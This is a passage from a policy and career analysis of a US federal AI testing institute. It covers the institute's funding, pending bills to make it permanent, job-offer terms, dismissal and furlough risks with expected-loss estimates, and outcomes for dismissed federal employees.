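|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Congress's appropriation for fiscal 2026 |
| About $15 million | The appropriation plus half of a $10 million technology loan |
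| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a minimal version of the institute |
| $27 million | The administration's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for carrying out all the assigned tasks |

The loan came from a federal fund for modernizing technology and covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, so it should have run out at the end of September 2026. The AP's November figure of $10 million is probably the institute's whole current budget.

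The administration did request more money for the institute, an increase from $11 million to $28 million according to NIST (2026), which gives slightly higher figures than IFP. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs by about 14 percent, so the institute was a priority. On May 13, the House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 to approve a spending bill that covers NIST (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). There is no sign that Congress has enacted it, although fiscal 2027 began in October.

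IFP estimated the cost of a fully equipped institute by listing the tasks from the AI Action Plan and Lutnick's 2025 announcement and working out the staff each would need. It consulted testing organizations and compared staffing at similar institutes. The largest item was $24.6 million for developing tests and standards. Running the tests and monitoring the field would cost another $13.7 million. IFP then added support staff, overhead, outside contracts and computing.

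For its $84 million total, IFP assumes that the institute should do everything on the list, but it acknowledges that the AI Action Plan recommends these tasks and does not legally require them. IFP's $26 million version is probably a better guide to the institute's near-term needs, and the 2027 request would just cover it.

Comparisons with the British institute's funding vary because they use different figures for the American institute's budget. Transformer put the American budget at about $15 million and reported that the British institute had almost six times as much. The AP used $10 million and put the ratio at about eight to one. Both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

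### Bills to make the institute permanent

No law requires the institute to exist. The bill closest to changing this is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors with support from both parties. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 on June 25, 2026. The bill would rename the institute again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

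Obernolte thought $20 million was too little. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove a cap on how many critical technical experts the institute could hire, but he withdrew both. The committee's chairman promised to work on the funding level later. Transformer reported that a House rule prevented the committee from going above $20 million.

The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the institute out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, State or War, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety.

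A broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. It would keep the institute in the Commerce Department but outside NIST, and put it in charge of licensing the private auditors of AI companies. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the bill in June. The draft would also override many state AI laws, which most Democrats opposed. Transformer reported in July that this had left the bill almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

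AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a page that tracks the narrower bill, lists no action after the June committee vote. As of early December 2026, the full House does not appear to have voted on the bill, which would also have to pass the Senate. If it has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

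## Judging a job offer from the institute

None of the institute's six teams was hiring as of September 30, 2026, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. Earlier applications may still lead to offers, and NIST may start hiring again if Congress raises the budget. Any offers would probably be for jobs like those NIST advertised between December 2025 and May 2026. The jobs require US citizenship and in-person work in Washington or San Francisco.

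### Reading the offer

An applicant should first find out whether the job has an end date. Most of the recent notices allowed an extension of "up to four years", but the first appointment could be much shorter. The applicant therefore needs to know when it ends and which official decides on extensions.

The source of the salary matters almost as much. The technology loan that supplemented the institute's budget should have run out in September 2026. IFP lists other money that could pay for staff, including payments from other agencies that buy tests from the institute and a Commerce Department fund for one-time investments. NIST could also use its main research account, which holds about $1.1 billion, roughly 70 percent of it flexible. A post that depends on one-time money is likely to end when that money runs out. The main account is steadier, but the institute competes with NIST's laboratories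 for it.

These questions are worth putting to the hiring manager in writing:

- Is the post term or permanent, and is it in the competitive or the excepted service?
- On what date does probation end, does earlier federal work count toward it, and who signs the certification?
- Which account pays the salary, and for how long?
- Is the post in Schedule Policy/Career, or has anyone proposed moving it there?
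- Who will supervise the work and receive the results, and can the employee publish them?
- Which investments or past employers would keep the employee off particular projects?

NIST requires new staff to file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of joining and every year after that. Someone who owns shares in an AI company should ask the ethics office before joining whether they would have to sell them, since a forced sale could cost more than a period of unemployment.

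A manager can't promise certification, because the agency has sole discretion over it. Written answers still help, since they show which terms NIST has settled. The applicant should also keep any current job until NIST has made a final offer and set a start date. Mitchell reported that, according to the Commerce Department, Burns lost the directorship before he had finished onboarding.

AI jobs elsewhere in NIST are also worth comparing with the offer. NIST has advertised for a coordinator to represent it in bodies that write AI standards. The notice mentions a probationary period but no time limit, so the job is probably permanent. It is in the Software and Systems Division, so it should depend less on the institute's budget and politics, but it involves negotiating standards instead of testing models.

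### How the job can go wrong

Dismissal is the best-known risk, but it is not the one that has affected the institute's staff most since 2025.

| What can happen | Who is most at risk | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal on probation | Anyone in the first year, and some excepted-service hires in the second | Very little |
| A term or its funding ends | Term staff, especially those on one-time money | None after the end date |
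| Reduction in force | Teams whose work the agency drops, and staff with weak reviews | A formal ranking and an appeal to OPM |
| Unpaid furlough in a shutdown | Staff without savings | Back pay under a 2019 law |
| Removal over a past employer | Directors and other prominent hires | Little for a newcomer |
| The post survives but the work changes | Researchers who came to publish, or to study loss of control | They can resign |

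Probation at least ends on a known date. Someone who has heard nothing from officials by the tenth month should ask about certification and start looking for other work. A term employee who gets through the first year is next at risk when the term ends, because an agency that wants fewer staff only has to let the appointment lapse.

A furlough mostly delays income. At a salary of $195,200, six weeks without pay would delay about $22,500. Someone with savings can manage that, but it is a serious problem after paying to move to Washington.

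Burns, who was going to run the institute, is the only person reported to have lost a job there because of a past employer. Paul Christiano once led a team at OpenAI, according to the Department of Commerce, and was still head of AI safety in July 2026. But Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, was in a legal fight with the administration. A former Anthropic employee in an ordinary technical post would attract less attention than Burns did, but should ask before accepting whether having worked there could put the job at risk.

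A change in the work is probably the most likely of the six. NIST advertised for a research scientist whose duties included writing research publications and publicizing findings through blog posts. By November 2026 the institute had stopped publishing. ABC News reported that the former officials who described the institute's new reporting line to the AP asked for anonymity to avoid repercussions for current staff, which suggests that employees may not feel free to object in public.

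### What the risk of dismissal costs

NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, a notice from December 2025, offered between $120,579 and $195,200 a year. Someone on the top salary who spent six months out of work after a dismissal would lose $97,600 in pay. Multiplying that loss by its probability gives the expected loss, which can be compared with a loss that is certain.

The 2025 dismissals suggest two estimates of the probability of losing the job. The 497 reported cuts were about 15 percent of NIST's 3,400 employees, which gives an expected loss of about $14,600. The 73 actual cuts were about 2 percent, which gives an expected loss of about $2,000.

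Both rates are shares of all NIST staff, including thousands of established employees whom the agency could not easily dismiss, so neither is a forecast for one applicant. The rate among probationary employees is more relevant to a new hire. Among those on the reported list, the dismissal rate also happened to be about 15 percent, so the higher figure is closer to what NIST's probationers faced. At the 11 agencies GAO studied, at most about 6 percent of probationers left involuntarily in 2025, which would make the expected loss about $6,000.

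Even the dismissal rate for probationers is misleading for the institute, because its staff would probably keep or lose their jobs together. Almost none of them lost their jobs in 2025, but a full purge of probationers would have removed nearly everyone. An applicant therefore has to guess how likely a purge is during probation and how likely it would be to include the institute, since the events of 2025 don't establish either chance. If, for example, the first chance is 10 percent and the second 80 percent, the combined risk is 8 percent and the expected loss is about $7,800.

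The calculation also leaves out factors that could raise or lower the loss. Colleagues dismissed in the same week would have similar skills and apply to the same few testing organizations, so the search could take longer than six months. A full year out of work would double every figure above. Someone who moved for the job might also have to pay to move again. However, unemployment benefits and lower taxes would offset part of the loss, and an applicant who chose a job in industry instead could lose that job too.

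Lower pay is probably a bigger cost than the risk of dismissal. The Congressional Budget Office found that federal employees with doctorates or professional degrees earned 29 percent less than their private-sector counterparts, with about equal benefits, according to Fortune (2025). If $195,200 is 29 percent below the market, the private salary would be about $275,000. The difference of roughly $80,000 a year is certain, and it is more than five times the expected loss from a 15 percent risk of dismissal. The gap may well be larger for AI researchers, since the 29 percent is an average over many professions. NIST's *AI Evaluations Scientist, Biological AI Models* (2026) raised the top salary by only $2,000, which barely narrows the gap.

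The main reason to accept such a pay cut is the work itself, which the calculation leaves out. A few thousand dollars of expected loss shouldn't decide the question for someone willing to give up $80,000 a year to do this work. They should worry more that the work might change, because that could remove their reason for taking the job.

### How dismissed federal staff fared

No data track where the more than 300,000 people who left the government went, according to Axios' *Where federal workers landed after Trump's purge* (2026), though President Trump claimed in January 2026 that they were getting better jobs at much higher pay. The job market they faced was poor. Unemployment in Washington rose from 5 percent to 6.9 percent in the year to November 2025, and the nonprofits and consultancies that might have hired them were losing federal money. One job-matching service for local government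 had more than 12,000 profiles and had placed 182 people. By July 2025, unemployment claims from laid-off federal workers were up nearly 60 percent from a year earlier, according to Marketplace's *Fired federal workers face a challenging job market* (2025).

The most detailed evidence on probationary employees comes from a survey that a group of them ran in early 2026 to check Judge Alsup's remark that the people dismissed had "moved on with their lives and found new jobs". More than 300 people from 12 departments responded. *Intro To The Probationary Project* (27 UNIHTED, 2026) reports that 21 percent of respondents were unemployed and 7 percent worked part-time on January 31, 2026, almost a year after the dismissals. Among those with jobs, 49 percent earned significantly less than before and another 19 percent earned less.

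Government Executive's *They were told they'd move on* (2026) reports that a quarter of respondents returned to their posts, and another 15 percent returned and then lost them again. Two interviewees had turned down reinstatement because they expected to lose the job again in a layoff. *The Probationary Project*, by 27 UNIHTED, reports that 13 percent took out loans and 15 percent drew on retirement savings. About 71 percent applied for unemployment benefits, and states refused 22 percent of those applicants.

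These results probably overstate the career risk to a specialist at the institute. Respondents chose to take part, and those still struggling had more reason to do so. Nobody verified their identities. Many had worked in fields such as marine science and public health, which offer few equivalent jobs outside government. An engineer who can test AI models has more potential employers.

Technical skill did not protect everyone, though. Michigan Public's *A judge ruled their firings were illegal* describes a health technology expert whom the government hired in 2024 from 1,300 applicants for three posts. He received a strong performance review a month before his dismissal. More than six months after it, at 50, he still had no job, and New York State had not decided his claim for unemployment benefits.

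Former employees can try to return to government, but they will have competition. The Tech Force, a federal program aimed at young technologists, had received 6,000 applications by early 2026, according to Defense One (2026). Of the survey's respondents who found new work, only about 11 percent found it in the federal government.

Much less is known about people who left the institute itself. The AP mentioned departures but not where they went, and the survey has no separate results for AI specialists. Reich had a position at Stanford to return to, so his case shows little about how someone without a job to return to would fare.

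Most of the institute's staff kept their jobs in 2025, so evidence about people who stayed is at least as relevant as evidence about dismissals. *Personnel Reform and the Federal Workforce* (Fenizia and Makridis, 2026) uses a quarterly Gallup panel of about 20,000 workers to compare federal employees with similar state and local government staff before and after the 2025 personnel changes. Federal employees' job satisfaction fell by about 0.4 standard deviations by the second quarter of 2025 and was still well below trend in the first quarter of 2026. Burnout rose too, most sharply among newer workers. The share looking for another job rose by about eight percentage points in early 2025, but the increase disappeared within the year.

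The study covers the whole government, and NIST may differ. But it is stronger evidence than the survey of dismissed workers because it makes a comparison with state and local staff. It suggests that a new employee who keeps the job could still have an unpleasant year.

### Ways to limit the damage

Savings are the simplest protection because an employee can build them without anyone's permission. They cover a furlough as well as a dismissal. Six months of living expenses would match the calculation above, but based on the survey, a year's worth seems safer for someone with few other job prospects. Savings are least common among people straight out of a doctorate, who are the most likely to need them.

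A written agreement to return to a previous employer is better. Universities are well suited to this, as Reich's loan from Stanford shows, but the employee has to go back by an agreed date or give up the guarantee. A similar promise from an AI company would create a conflict of interest, since the institute tests such companies' models, and would probably keep the employee off work involving that company.

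A temporary assignment reduces the career risk further, because the person keeps their original job. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, staff of universities, state governments and some nonprofits can work at a federal agency, normally for up to two years with a possible extension of two more. If the agency ends the assignment early, they return to their employer. Private companies can't take part, and the employer may have to keep paying some of the salary. IFP regards such assignments as a stopgap, which is a fair criticism for the institute but matters less to the individual.

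Temporary assignments also let people try the institute before committing. Conrad Stosz came from the White House budget office in April 2024 and became the institute's permanent head of policy that August, according to MeriTalk. Someone who made the same move today might have to start probation again.

Fellowships provide outside support and a quicker way into the institute, but they have end dates, and a fellow may not get a place there. One of the institute's teams, Applied Systems, takes part in a National Academies research associateship program that accepts applications in February and August. An associateship may be no safer than a regular job, since postdoctoral researchers were also on NIST's reported dismissal list in February 2025.

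### What career advisers recommend

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people choose careers with a large social impact, recommends government AI policy work to people suited to it. It judges jobs mainly by the good they do, so its advice gives lost income less weight than an applicant with a family might.

The main argument for joining the institute is that people who can carry out good ideas are scarcer than the ideas themselves. Officials often defer to experts, so even fairly junior staff can make a difference, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*. The best counterargument is that the institute has often lacked influence over the decisions that matter. Its tests had little effect on the export controls of 2026, and the June order gave other agencies the lead on testing for hacking ability. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* advises readers to ask whether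 an organization controls money or rules, or can reliably influence those who do. The institute has very little control over money or rules. Its closer ties to the White House could bring it influence, but they haven't yet.

The same guide puts great weight on the contacts, skills and credentials that a job provides. The institute offers good contacts and skills, since its staff work with leading AI companies and national security agencies. But published work is also a credential, and the institute no longer offers many chances to publish. Losing those chances hurts a young researcher more than someone who already has a reputation.

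80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step into AI policy, because promotion to an influential post takes too long. It makes an exception for people who already have substantial experience outside government. Many of the institute's hires would qualify for this exception, since NIST asked for at least a year of specialized experience equivalent to grade GS-12, well above entry level. The warning applies more to a recent graduate, who might do better with a fellowship or a job in Congress.

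80,000 Hours itself lists low job security, high turnover and burnout as drawbacks. In its *Ask a career advisor*, written two months into 2025, an adviser nonetheless told a federal employee with almost four years in AI policy that staying could be worthwhile. She expected the government to become gradually more stable. Her prediction was about half right for the institute, which kept its technical staff but not its directors. Her advice is also weaker for an outsider, who may have to give up a secure job and start on probation.

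A more troubling objection is that staff may help the government appear to be managing AI risks when it isn't. 80,000 Hours raises this about government work in general, and it applies more strongly to an institute that tests models but doesn't publish the results. The best answer is that officials will probably cite the tests no matter who runs them, and that worse testers would make the public less safe. But this holds only if someone in government acts on the findings, so an applicant should ask who receives them.

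Timing is a stronger reason to accept an offer from the institute than its critics acknowledge. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who expect the most important AI decisions within three to five years should move into AI-focused work early. A four-year term at the institute covers most of the period these people care about, so its end date is a smaller drawback than it would be in an ordinary career.
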